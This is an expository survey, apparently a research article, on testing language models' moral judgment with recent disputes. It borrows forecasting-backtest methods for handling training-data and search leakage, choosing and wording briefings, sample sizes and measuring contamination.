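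El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks on 93 yes-or-no questions for which the search had found at least one page that revealed the answer. With no pages, the model they tested had a Brier score of 0.244 (lower is better). An average of 73 pages without leaks made almost no difference (0.242), but about five pages with leaks lowered the score to 0.108, which on its own would suggest that the model was an excellent forecaster. The effect across a whole backtest would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions with a known leak.

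Removing leaky pages isn't enough, because the search engine ranks old pages by what people have since found important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, a year before the pandemic made the city's Institute of Virology famous, and the institute still appeared prominently in the results. They strongly suspect that the ranking caused this, but can't prove it.

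Search ranking may matter more in a moral test than in forecasting. Suppose an evaluator backtests the dispute over Character.AI's chats with a search cutoff of September 2026, just before the bankruptcy. An old profile of the company may now appear beside a headline about the attorneys general who objected to the sale. A search for the privacy policy may put the sentence about not selling personal information at the top, because so many articles have quoted it since. The model can learn from the headline and the ranking which considerations people found important, though not who was right. Identifying those considerations is a large part of what the test should measure. Omissions can also be informative, since a scheme missing from a recently updated list of privacy scandals probably never became one.

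El Lahib and colleagues recommend storing dated copies of web pages and letting the model search only those, though they didn't test this. They mention an existing system that uses such copies but still ranks them with live Google search, which brings back the ranking problem.

### Approximate cutoffs and system prompts

A backtest without search still depends on the training cutoff being accurate. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the model was trained on nothing later. A stated cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, and not the human ratings collected later to adjust the model's answers.

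Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco. The meeting was announced only on 8 November, so the model seemed to have information from after its stated cutoff. But Paleka and colleagues add in a footnote that in October, newspapers were already discussing a visit, and the model could have guessed the most likely date.

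It would be even harder to tell whether a model had seen later material about a moral dispute. An evaluator can at least ask about the meeting and check the answer, because the meeting has a date. If a model has absorbed a handful of late opinion pieces about the insurer, its answer may contain one or two better arguments, which the evaluator can't date. The ratings that developers collect after the cutoff are a particular concern because, although they probably teach a model little about the news, they could teach it how raters like to see a current controversy handled.

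The release date is a firmer limit than the stated cutoff. Most developers do not change a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, after they release that version, so its training cannot include anything later. In the insurer example, the training data was supposed to end in January and the dispute began in June. The dispute cannot be in the weights if the developer released the model in April, but it can be if the release came in August, despite the January cutoff. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the cutoff as an alternative, but concede that this may soon amount to using the release date, because cutoffs are moving closer to release dates.

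Developers can give a chatbot new information after its release by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. In 2025 the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude chatbot reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January of that year, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A developer could also instruct a model to present both sides of a contested subject or to avoid taking a position, and a moral test would then measure the company's policy instead of the model's judgment. Evaluators can avoid this by using the developer's programming interface, where they write the system prompt themselves, and by storing that prompt with the answers.

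### Copying other people's forecasts

A model may have access to other forecasters' predictions even if it has no information about the outcome. For example, people on Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their bets. A model with access to those pages can match the human forecasters by repeating their probability. Paleka and colleagues call comparisons between such a model and the crowd circular.

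Each market question on ForecastBench comes with the market's price from ten days before the deadline, which serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. The organizers run their own models with and without this price. Dominus reports that the models scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 50 points. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts worse on average.

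For all 527 entrants with enough resolved questions, Dominus also compared their forecasts with the price they had received. Of these entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, and the strongest AI entry came closest. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price does not show how the forecaster arrived at it.

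The equivalent problem in a moral dispute is that a model can repeat published opinion. Within a few days of the news about Character.AI, officials had made statements and reporters had quoted privacy experts. A model with access to these could restate them fluently, and panel members who had read the same coverage would probably find the answer sensible, though nobody could tell from it whether the model had weighed the arguments itself.

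Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts to deal with copying. Evaluators can likewise keep the panel's answers private, but they cannot hide what newspapers publish about a dispute. For forecasting, Paleka and colleagues propose showing every system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it. Evaluators of moral judgment could similarly write a summary of the main published opinions on a dispute and have graders mark it alongside the model's answer, without knowing which is which. If the model's answer scores no better than the summary, the model has shown a useful ability to find and condense opinions rather than moral judgment.

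This adaptation is weaker than the original because it relies on graders to judge whether an answer improves on the crowd's, and they may prefer the answer closest to what they have read. In forecasting, the Brier score measures that improvement once the outcome is known.

### Testing with search off and with search on

Keeping published opinion away from the model makes the test cleaner but less realistic. Models in use can look up a dispute, so a user who asks about the sale of Character.AI's chats will often get an answer based on articles published that morning.

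How much search helps is unclear even in forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, calls effective search arguably the most critical component of good forecasting. Karger and colleagues found in 2024 that recent news did not improve their models' scores. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same older model, DeepSeek-R1, giving them different search tools and one of them none. The differences in performance were small enough to be noise. The tools and models vary too much between these tests to settle the question.

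In a moral test, the choice is between supplying the facts in a briefing and letting the model find them.

With search off, the model works only from the briefing, so the test measures whether it can reach a sound verdict on a fixed set of facts. The panel reads the same text, so its answers can be compared with the model's, and other researchers can repeat the test later. The drawback, which Snoswell and colleagues raised about short written cases, is that whoever wrote the briefing has already picked out what matters.

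When the model can search the web, the test measures the whole system that people use. The model has to find the facts, decide which sources to trust and notice when something is missing, all of which are part of moral competence in practice. But the model may copy a good answer from someone else, and the test is hard to repeat because the web changes from week to week. Evaluators should at least save a copy of every page the model opened.

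Running the test both with and without search, then comparing the scores, would be best. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 60 percent of the items with search off and 80 percent with search on. The gain may come from facts that the briefings lacked or from other people's verdicts. To separate these, the evaluators can add the facts from the pages the model opened to the briefings, leave out the opinions, and run the test again with search off. If the score stays near 80 percent, the facts explain the gain; if it falls back towards 60, the opinions probably do. The division will not be clean, because reporters choose their facts partly by what critics have said.

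As another check, evaluators could ask with search on in the first days of a dispute, when there is little opinion to find, and repeat the test a month later with the same frozen model. Any shift larger than the usual variation between runs must then come from what has appeared on the web in the meantime. Search could also make answers worse, if the model adopts the view of whichever side has published most.

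### What carries over to moral disputes

Of the methods forecasting tournaments use, prospective collection applies most directly to moral disputes. If evaluators write each item as the dispute arises, they cannot select it for how it turned out or fill the briefing with details that only later seemed important. Using a model's release date as the cutoff also works as well for disputes as for events, as long as the evaluators control the system prompt.

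A forecast locked before an event cannot have used the outcome, however close the deadline was. Evaluators can also lock a model's answers about a moral dispute, but the dispute has no comparable moment, because published opinion builds up from the first day. They should therefore lock the answers as soon after the emergence date as they can and record what had already been published by then.

The human panel needs the same deadline as the model. ForecastBench and Metaculus both collect human and machine forecasts at about the same time, so that neither side has more recent news. Good Judgment's complaint about forecasts from 2024 would apply more strongly to a moral panel, whose members may change their minds as the argument develops. Researchers who compare a new model with last year's panel could mistake a change in public opinion for an error by the model.

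Precautions that depend on resolving questions do not carry over to moral tests. In spring 2026 Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions, and it dropped at least one of its questions for the professionals because the wording was too ambiguous to resolve. Trying to resolve a question exposes such ambiguity, but an ambiguous moral question can stay in a test indefinitely. El Lahib and colleagues could measure leakage by how much it improved scores against known outcomes. A moral test has no known answers, so leaked opinion will look like closer agreement with the panel, and evaluators need other ways to estimate its effect.

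Because forecasting questions eventually resolve, it is also reasonable to use the crowd's forecast as a temporary standard. In the original ForecastBench design, Karger and colleagues scored open market questions against the current crowd forecast, reasoning that it tends to approach the truth as the deadline nears, and replaced that score once the outcome was known. Majority opinion on a moral dispute may also move towards the right answer, but there is no deadline by which it must do so, and no outcome that would later replace a score based on it.

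## Choosing and describing the disputes

Evaluators who collect disputes as they arise must choose where to look for them and what rule to use for deciding which to keep. Both choices affect the score, as does the wording of the briefing that explains each dispute to the model.

### Where to find disputes

The tests described so far drew on an advice column and a Reddit forum, which mostly contain private dilemmas. Other sources have dated records of public controversies.

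| Source | Dating | Variety | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice columns | Publication date; the letter may be older | Family, friends and work | Editors pick letters that make good reading |
| Forums | Exact time of posting | Mostly private conflicts, in large numbers | One party tells the story |
| Court dockets | Exact filing date, but the conduct may be years older | Wide, wherever the law offers a claim | Favours people with lawyers; legal issues crowd out moral ones |
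| Content-moderation appeals | Dates of the post, the decision and the appeal | Online speech and images | The platform's rules frame the question |
| Bills | Exact date of introduction | Very wide | Slow and partisan; legislators copy one another's bills |
| Politicians' posts | Exact time of posting | Whatever politicians campaign on | Each post argues for one side |

Disputes are easiest to collect from forums, but forum users usually side with the poster. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the four tested models blamed only the other party in 55.6 percent of cases, which is consistent with this tendency. A model could therefore score fairly well on a set of these disputes by always siding with the poster.

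In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) used a mechanical rule to select politicians' posts. They collected 108,125 posts that 216 politicians in 27 countries had published on X between January 2023 and April 2026. They removed reposts, greetings, posts with links or mentions, and posts that a small language model classified as uncontroversial. A program then sorted the remaining posts from each country's ruling bloc into 100 groups by meaning, did the same for the opposition bloc, and kept the most typical post in each group. This left 4,600 posts from 23 countries.

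Other researchers could repeat this procedure, and because every post is dated, they could keep only those written after a model's release. The procedure would work less well for finding new disputes. When Osman and colleagues checked their controversy filter against human labels, it caught only 65 percent of the controversial posts. Keeping the most typical post in each group also favours familiar arguments over odd ones, and the posts with links were probably the most likely to have been written in response to a specific event.

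Taking a fixed share of items from each source would keep any one source's bias from dominating. It would still miss disputes among people who don't sue, campaign or post in public, because those disputes appear in none of the sources.

### Headlines and sampling rules

Testing a model only on controversies that made the news can overstate how well it judges. Editors prefer stories with a famous company or a sympathetic victim, and these are often easier to judge than the ones they pass over. Suppose 200 disputes arise in three months and 20 of them make national headlines. If a model gives acceptable answers to 18 of those 20 and to 108 of the other 180, it scores 90 percent on the headline disputes but 63 percent on all 200.

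Headline disputes also attract the most commentary, so they are the hardest to hide from a model that can search the web. Evaluators who choose freely among news stories will tend to pick the ones they think have a clear answer.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by writing a sampling rule before the collection period. The rule specifies the sources, the dates, the conditions a dispute must meet and the number to take from each source. For example, evaluators could list every complaint filed in three named courts in a given month that concerns a product less than a year old, then draw five at random. They would publish the full list with their reasons for excluding anything. If the rule works badly, they can change it for the next round but not the current one.

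Random drawing also lets evaluators oversample the rarer kinds of dispute. For example, they could keep every changed question but only one in ten of the more common new cases, then count each new case they kept ten times when estimating performance on the whole list. They can't make that correction for hand-picked items, because nobody knows how likely each item was to be chosen.

A fixed rule doesn't make the sources themselves fair. A random sample of lawsuits still represents only lawsuits.

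### AdAEM: searching for questions that divide models

A program can also write questions and keep those that best reveal differences between models. *AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method because models gave nearly identical answers to existing questionnaires, which ask, for instance, whether it is important to be ambitious. It describes a model's answers using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and self-direction.

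For a question x, let pᵢ(v|x) be the probability that model i expresses the values v in its answer, and let p̂(v|x) describe the values already expressed in the question. With K models, AdAEM looks for the question x that maximizes

JSD[p₁(v|x), …, p_K(v|x)] + (β/K) Σᵢ JS[p̂(v|x), pᵢ(v|x)].

The first term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the models are from one another. It is the mean distance of each model's distribution from the average of all the models' distributions. With two models and two values, if one model expresses security 90 percent of the time and self-direction 10 percent, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is 0.53 bits. With splits of 60–40 and 40–60 it is 0.03 bits, and if the models agree exactly it is zero. The second term favours questions to which the models express values different from those in the question, so that they do not just echo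 its wording. Duan and colleagues set β, the weight of this term, to 1.

The search began with 1,535 general topics, such as overwork and renewable energy. In each of 1,500 rounds, the program chose a topic that had produced informative questions or that it had seldom tried, then used language models to write new questions about it. It reworded these questions using the answers of four cheaper models, then scored them with a group of nine models. The search produced 12,310 questions, which Duan and colleagues used to compare 16 models.

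The scores respond to a model's values. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to favour a particular value, its score for that value rose by 31 percent and its scores for opposing values fell by 58 percent. But AdAEM records the values in a model's reasons, whichever side the model takes. If two models both condemn the insurer that listens to its customers' homes, one citing security and the other self-direction, the question can count as highly informative even though the verdicts agree. To compare verdicts, evaluators would have to replace v with the verdict.

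#### Are the selected questions representative?

Questions chosen because models differ on them are not a fair sample of the questions models face. If models agree on 900 of 1,000 disputes and the search draws only on the other 100, the score is weak evidence of everyday performance. Duan and colleagues found that the search concentrated on fewer topics as it ran more rounds, which they warn may reduce diversity.

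This matters less if the aim is to rank models, since a question that every model answers alike doesn't help rank them. Exam designers drop such questions for the same reason. But models trained on similar text may share the same moral mistake, and the more uniformly they make it, the lower AdAEM scores the question that would expose it. An evaluator who relied on this method alone could discard the questions that reveal the most important failures, which is a worse problem than an unrepresentative average. It seems better to use a random sample for the main score and to report results separately for the questions that divide models.

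#### Are the issues really recent?

Duan and colleagues also claim that AdAEM can reach recent issues that most models have not memorized. They had several GPT models generate questions and found that the dates of the events mentioned tracked each model's training cutoff. GPT-4o, for example, asked whether protests in Germany against sending arms to Ukraine were justified. The method can use newly released models to update the questions.

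Those issues are new only to older models. The model that wrote the question about Germany had learned about the war, and whatever people had written about it, from its training data. A model with the same or a later cutoff may have been trained on the same arguments. The 2025 abstract of *AdAEM* described its topics as the latest controversial ones, but the abstract of the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls them "diverse controversial topics".

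The method can still supply items for a backtest. A generator with training data up to June 2026 could write questions about that spring for a model released in January. But this never works for the newest model, which is usually the one people want to test. The generator's knowledge of how a debate went may also affect its wording. Giving it dated documents from after every tested model's release would solve the first problem, and would partly solve the second if the documents come from the first days of the dispute.

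### GETA: matching difficulty to the model

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, address a different weakness of fixed tests, which is that they become too easy as models improve. Their method, GETA, generates new items at a difficulty suited to each model. It borrows a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(a − b))).

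Here a is the model's ability, which in GETA means how well its answers conform to human values, b is the item's difficulty, and c measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. When c is 1 and ability is three units above difficulty, it succeeds 95 percent of the time, so another success adds little information. An item's information is c²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of success, and it is more than five times as large when P is 50 percent as when P is 95 percent.

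GETA first estimates these quantities from existing items and trains a language model to write items of a requested difficulty. It then estimates the tested model's ability, generates items near that level, has all the tested models answer them, and estimates how hard the items were. It uses items close to the requested difficulty in the ability estimate and those far from it to train the generator, which learns to write harder items than any in the original set. Jiang and colleagues report that the resulting scores agree better with models' behaviour on unseen items than scores from other methods do.

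The formula requires every answer to be marked acceptable or unacceptable. Evaluators can usually agree on the mark for abusive language, but a controversial dispute has no agreed answer, so "difficulty" could just mean that people disagree. Newly written items also aren't necessarily about new controversies, because the generator draws on information it already has.

GETA's way of estimating difficulty could still be useful. Evaluators could have people answer the same items as the model, estimate each item's difficulty from the people's scores, and pair every changed question with a new case that people found equally hard. If the model's scores on the changed questions and the new cases still differed, that would be better evidence that it relies on familiar arguments.

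### Facts and verdicts in a briefing

The wording of a briefing can give away the verdict. "An insurer is listening in on families at home" and "An insurer offers a discount to customers who let it analyse sounds in their homes" both accurately describe the same scheme, but a model needs little moral judgment to condemn it after reading the first. A writer can also steer the model through the choice of facts, for instance by leaving out what customers pay if they refuse.

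*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* suggests which changes to a dispute's description matter most. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the researchers asked again with the same text. Telling the story from a different point of view or without the forum's jargon changed 24.3 percent, although two reviewers checked 100 of the altered texts and found the same conflict in all of them. Short additions meant to sway the model changed 10.8 percent, but not always in the intended direction. Narrators who added a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" received slightly more blame. Evaluators should therefore write every briefing from the same point of view and attribute claims about who is right to the people who make them.

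However, a cleaner briefing leaves less work for the model, as Snoswell and colleagues objected. Two projects from Lazar's lab tested whether models can pick out the morally relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

### Two experiments on finding what matters

Kilov and colleagues had six models and members of the public analyse short scenarios in five steps: list the morally relevant features, weight them, give reasons for their importance, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Online raters then saw pairs of analyses of the same scenario and chose the better one on each step. The researchers used the first answer from each model but selected the best of several human answers for the comparison.

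The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published datasets and 590 raters. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any step.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language that might hint at an answer. The scenarios mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. A new group of 586 raters also judged answers by professional philosophers. The table gives the approximate share of comparisons each model would win against the human answer on the first step, which is identifying relevant features. The shares are calculated from the published coefficients, and a dash means no significant difference.

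| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features in the new scenarios. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini did better than people at noticing missing information. The philosophers did no better than the public on any step, but this may reflect the raters' judgment as much as the philosophers' ability.

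The reversal fits the worry that published scenarios make models look better than they are, but the new scenarios differed from the old ones in two ways. They could not have appeared in the models' training data, and they contained fewer hints and more noise. Either difference could have caused the drop. Presenting each new dispute in both a clean and a noisy version would separate the two effects. Kilov and colleagues also didn't rewrite the human and machine answers to sound alike, so differences in style could have affected the comparison.

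### The larger follow-up

The follow-up in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 generated scenarios. It no longer used human raters. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a clean scenario and of versions that added irrelevant details, short emotional stories or unrelated chat histories as distractions. A program then measured how similar the lists were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

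Average similarity between the clean and noisy lists ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models, compared with a baseline of 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated scenarios. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. Lazar concludes that the models "see right through the noise".

Besides Lazar's concern that the test may be too easy, there are two reasons not to treat the problem as solved. First, the follow-up measures stability, so a model that listed the same generic concerns every time would pass, as the paper notes. Second, and this may matter even more, the scenarios were selected for their moral language. The researchers scored each one with a dictionary of morally charged words, rejected those that scored too low, and preferred the highest scorers as the clearest examples. Kilov and colleagues had done nearly the opposite by removing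 loaded language. The follow-up therefore shows that current models can ignore clutter when the moral vocabulary is obvious, but it is weaker evidence about disputes described in neutral terms, which is how a good briefing should describe them.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, got a less reassuring result by measuring verdicts. Before each scenario, they inserted a short, morally irrelevant passage, such as a description of a foul smell. On dilemmas with no clearly right option, this shifted the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In the worst case, a small Google model judging everyday situations, the average shift was 48 points. Three of the four models were small and the fourth, GPT-4.1, is now old, so current models may well do better. The follow-up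 reused the same emotional stories, but it doesn't contradict these results, because a model can list the same considerations and still weigh them differently. Controversial disputes are also ambiguous almost by definition, so evaluators should check both the features a model lists and the verdict it gives.

### Keeping the writer's view out

Evaluators could give the model only source documents, such as the insurer's contract, its privacy policy and the first complaint. The model would then have to find the relevant facts itself, without being influenced by the evaluators' wording. But these documents are hardly neutral, since lawyers write complaints to persuade. They may also run to hundreds of pages. Few panel members will read that much, even though a model can, and comparing their judgments with the model's is fair only if both have the same information. Many disputes also produce no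 formal documents in their first weeks.

Because writers have opinions, evaluators can use paired briefings to try to balance them. A supporter and a critic of the scheme each describe it, using the same documents and word limit. The evaluators give the model each briefing separately and then both together. If the model approves after reading the supporter's version and disapproves after reading the critic's, its verdict depends on the presentation. But giving each side equal space can make a lopsided dispute look evenly balanced, and some disputes have more than two sides.

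A third check is to show a briefing to readers who have not followed the dispute and ask which side its writer favours. If the briefing is neutral, they should do no better than chance. When 20 readers guess at random between two sides, 15 or more will be right only about 2 percent of the time. This check can flag a neutral briefing as biased, because a fair account of an appalling scheme will make most readers suspect that its writer disapproves. Evaluators can reduce that problem by having a supporter and a critic each write a neutral briefing and asking readers which is which. Both briefings cover the same dispute, so readers who can tell them apart must be relying on tone or the choice of facts.

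These checks work best together. A supporter and a critic could agree on one short briefing, attach the source documents, and test the text on readers before the model sees it. Doing all this for every dispute is expensive, so evaluators might use paired briefings for only a random fifth of them to estimate how much wording affects the overall scores. No published study seems to have compared the three methods on the same disputes.

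### How many disputes a test needs

Good briefings take a lot of work to prepare, but a test with only a few disputes gives an imprecise estimate of a model's success rate. For n independent yes-or-no items and a true success rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 items and a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 11 percentage points. A 95 percent margin of error is about twice as large, so a model that answered half of the items acceptably could have a true rate anywhere from roughly 28 to 72 percent.

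Writing several items about each dispute helps less than it seems to, because a model that misunderstands a dispute will probably get several of its items wrong. Suppose a test has 400 items, ten on each of 40 disputes, and the correlation between results within a dispute is 0.3. The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per dispute and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 400 items give about as much information as 108 independent ones. At a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 4.8 points, nearly twice the 2.5 points for 400 independent items.

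| Design | Effective number of items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 disputes, 1 item each | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 disputes, 10 items each | 108 | 4.8 points |
| 80 disputes, 5 items each | 182 | 3.7 points |

If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between results on items about the same dispute, 40 disputes give an effective sample size of at most 40/0.3, or about 133, however many items evaluators write. Only adding disputes would raise that limit. Evaluators should estimate the actual correlation from their own results.

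Recruiting more raters doesn't make up for having few disputes. Kilov and colleagues planned for 2,016 comparisons in their first experiment and 2,688 in their second, enough to detect fairly small differences between systems on the scenarios they used. But each experiment had only 12 scenarios, and a different set might have changed the ranking.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring one, provided both answer the same items. Suppose that, in the test with 108 effective items, only the first model succeeds on 15 percent of items, only the second succeeds on 5 percent, and both succeed or both fail on the rest. The first model then scores 10 points higher, with a standard error of about 4 points, which is reasonably strong evidence that it is better.

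The uncertainty in the scores needs to be calculated separately for each grade of novelty. In the earlier example, a model answered 36 of 40 new cases acceptably but only 6 of 10 changed questions. Even if all 50 items are independent, the standard error of that 30-point gap is about 16 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 40 changed questions and the same success rates, the standard error would fall to about 9 points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

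## How long a set stays clean, and how to measure leakage

A set of disputes goes out of date as developers train new models on text about them. Evaluators therefore need to check whether a model's training data covered a dispute, and how much that improved its score.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier ones, evaluators suspect it memorized some of the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that models can fail this check on questions whose answers they should never have seen.

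One study tested five leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on market questions from ForecastBench. Each model got only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. The study split these by date into an earlier and a later half, and compared the model's Brier score with the crowd's on each. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check would have flagged all four as contaminated.

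Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. Training data covers the months just before the cutoff most densely, and the information then goes stale. Two months after its cutoff, a model still has nearly current figures on interest rates, but after a year it doesn't. This advantage is legitimate, but it looks the same as leakage in the scores. When Zhang and Stadie compared all five models on the same questions, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

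The explanation depends on the stated cutoffs being right. Zhang and Stadie argue that the shared window supports those dates, but a model trained on text up to mid-2025 would also show no gap in a window that starts in March 2026. Unreported later training data may explain part of the result, and the usual check can't rule this out because its outcome would look the same whether or not the stated cutoffs are right.

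A model that scores equally well before and after its cutoff may still have seen the test material. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that different ways of constructing questions from the same source material can produce very different trends in scores across the cutoff. According to Zhang and Stadie's summary of that work, scores on questions that a language model wrote or reworded didn't decline after the cutoff, even though the tested models had been exposed to the material. This matters for moral tests because evaluators may well use a language model to draft their briefings.

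Zhang and Stadie also prove that more data won't fix the problem. A model's observed error on questions from before its cutoff is the error it would have made with only legitimate information, minus the reduction due to leakage. The test measures only this difference, not either quantity separately. If the observed Brier score is 0.12, the leakage-free score could be anything from 0.12, with no leakage, to 1, the worst possible. A score of 1 is implausible, but 0.18 is quite plausible, and ruling it out takes information from outside the test.

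### How much a partial leak improves a score

A model doesn't have to memorize an answer to benefit from a leak. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome. If h is the honest forecast and y is the outcome (1 or 0), the model's forecast is

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y), so the leak shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w. The Brier score squares the error. If the honest score is b = (h − y)², the score with the leak is (1 − w)²b, and the improvement is

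b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²).

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.50 and the event happens, so b = 0.25. The table shows the effect of leaks of different sizes.

| Share absorbed (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.2025 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

With w = 0.3, the model already gets half the gain it would get from memorizing the answer, even though its forecast moves only from 0.50 to 0.65, which hardly looks like recall.

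The improvement also depends on b. If the model would have forecast 0.90 without the leak, b is 0.01, and a leak of the same size improves the score by only about 0.005. Leakage therefore has the most effect when the outcome was hard to foresee, so the percentage of questions a model has seen is a poor guide to how much its score is inflated.

The formula assumes that leaked information always improves the forecast, so it leaves out cases where an early report was wrong and made the forecast less accurate.

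### Three ways to detect or measure leakage

Zhang and Stadie propose three sources of outside information.

If evaluators know the cutoff, they can look for a sudden jump in error at that date. Without memorized outcomes, error should change gradually over time, but a model that has memorized outcomes loses that advantage at the cutoff. The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. It can be smaller because some questions that resolve just afterwards were practically decided before, such as an election with one-sided polls, and because the training data may lack text about the last events before the cutoff.

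Evaluators can also compare the model with an older one whose cutoff precedes all the questions. Suppose the newer model's Brier score is 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones, a change of 0.06. The older model scores 0.17 and 0.21 on the same groups, a change of 0.04 that can't come from leakage. The remaining 0.02 is the estimated leakage, so the newer model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.14. The older model may be worse overall, but the estimate is valid only if both models' scores would change by the same amount without leakage. A much weaker model tends to fail this condition because it makes little use of recent information. Zhang and Stadie estimated leakage of 0.020 when they compared Qwen3.5-35B with GPT-5, and 0.055 when they deliberately used the far weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, though neither estimate was statistically significant.

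The last method, paraphrase probes, needs no second model. Evaluators ask each question in several wordings and average the forecasts. If a model has partly memorized an answer, its forecast moves towards the outcome but not far enough, so the events it rates as likely happen even more often than it predicts. This pattern can reveal a partial leak but not its size, and it disappears when memorization is complete, because the forecasts then have no error. The method also fails if the model is overconfident for other reasons, unless evaluators correct for that first.

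#### Tests with planted leakage

To check these methods, Zhang and Stadie deliberately planted leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (words or word fragments) of ordinary text, mixed with invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated how the questions had resolved, while the other's left out the outcomes but gave the same recent background. They varied the number of documents per question from none to 64.

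On questions with no documents, the two copies scored about the same. One document improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 documents by 0.063. The gain at 64 documents ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. This roughly matches the formula, although the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

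The jump method detected the leak at the right date. The copy with the answers showed a jump of 0.052 at the planted cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy, and there was no such jump at an earlier control date. But the true average gain was only 0.024. Because 83 percent of the planted outcomes were "no", the copy given them became more likely to answer "no" to every question. This made it perform worse after the cutoff, where more of the answers were "yes", and so made the jump larger. A jump is therefore good evidence of a leak but only a rough measure of its size.

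Paraphrase probes worked only after the researchers corrected for overconfidence and subtracted the result for a clean copy of the model, which nobody testing a commercial model has. On real questions, the probes' results changed with the correction method, and Zhang and Stadie treat the probes as a secondary check.

Zhang and Stadie applied the methods to models in use and found one clear case of leakage. GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its stated cutoff of December 2025, measured against forecasts that older OpenAI models had made before the questions resolved. They found no significant leakage in five other models whose scores looked contaminated on the simple before-and-after comparison, but they say this part of the study could easily have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.10.

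### Measuring leakage without an outcome

A moral dispute has no outcome y to put into the formula. The nearest substitute is the panel distribution, the share of panel members who give each answer. *Proof of Time* (2026) makes a similar substitution when it scores models' judgments of research ideas against later signals such as citations and awards.

Suppose 70 percent of the panel call the insurer's listening scheme wrong, and a model with no leaked information calls it wrong in 40 percent of repeated runs. The squared distance between the two rates is 0.09. If leaked commentary moves the model halfway to the panel, to 55 percent, the squared distance falls to 0.0225. The improvement is again 75 percent of the maximum, because the algebra doesn't depend on y being 0 or 1.

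There is usually less to gain than in forecasting, however. If the panel splits evenly, no answer can be more than 50 points away, so b is at most 0.25, whereas in forecasting it can reach 1. Sampling error in an evenly split panel of 50 also adds about 0.005 to the expected squared distance, twice as much as an honest answer that is 5 points off.

The substitution also has more serious problems. An outcome stays the same whatever newspapers publish about it afterwards, but leaked commentary pulls a model towards published opinion, which may differ from the panel's. Suppose 40 percent of the panel call a scheme wrong, 90 percent of commentators do, and a model without the leak does so half the time. If the leak moves the model three tenths of the way towards the commentators, to 62 percent, its squared distance from the panel rises from 0.01 to about 0.048, which is a worse score. If leaks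 help on some disputes and hurt on others, the average score may not change even when the model has absorbed a lot of commentary.

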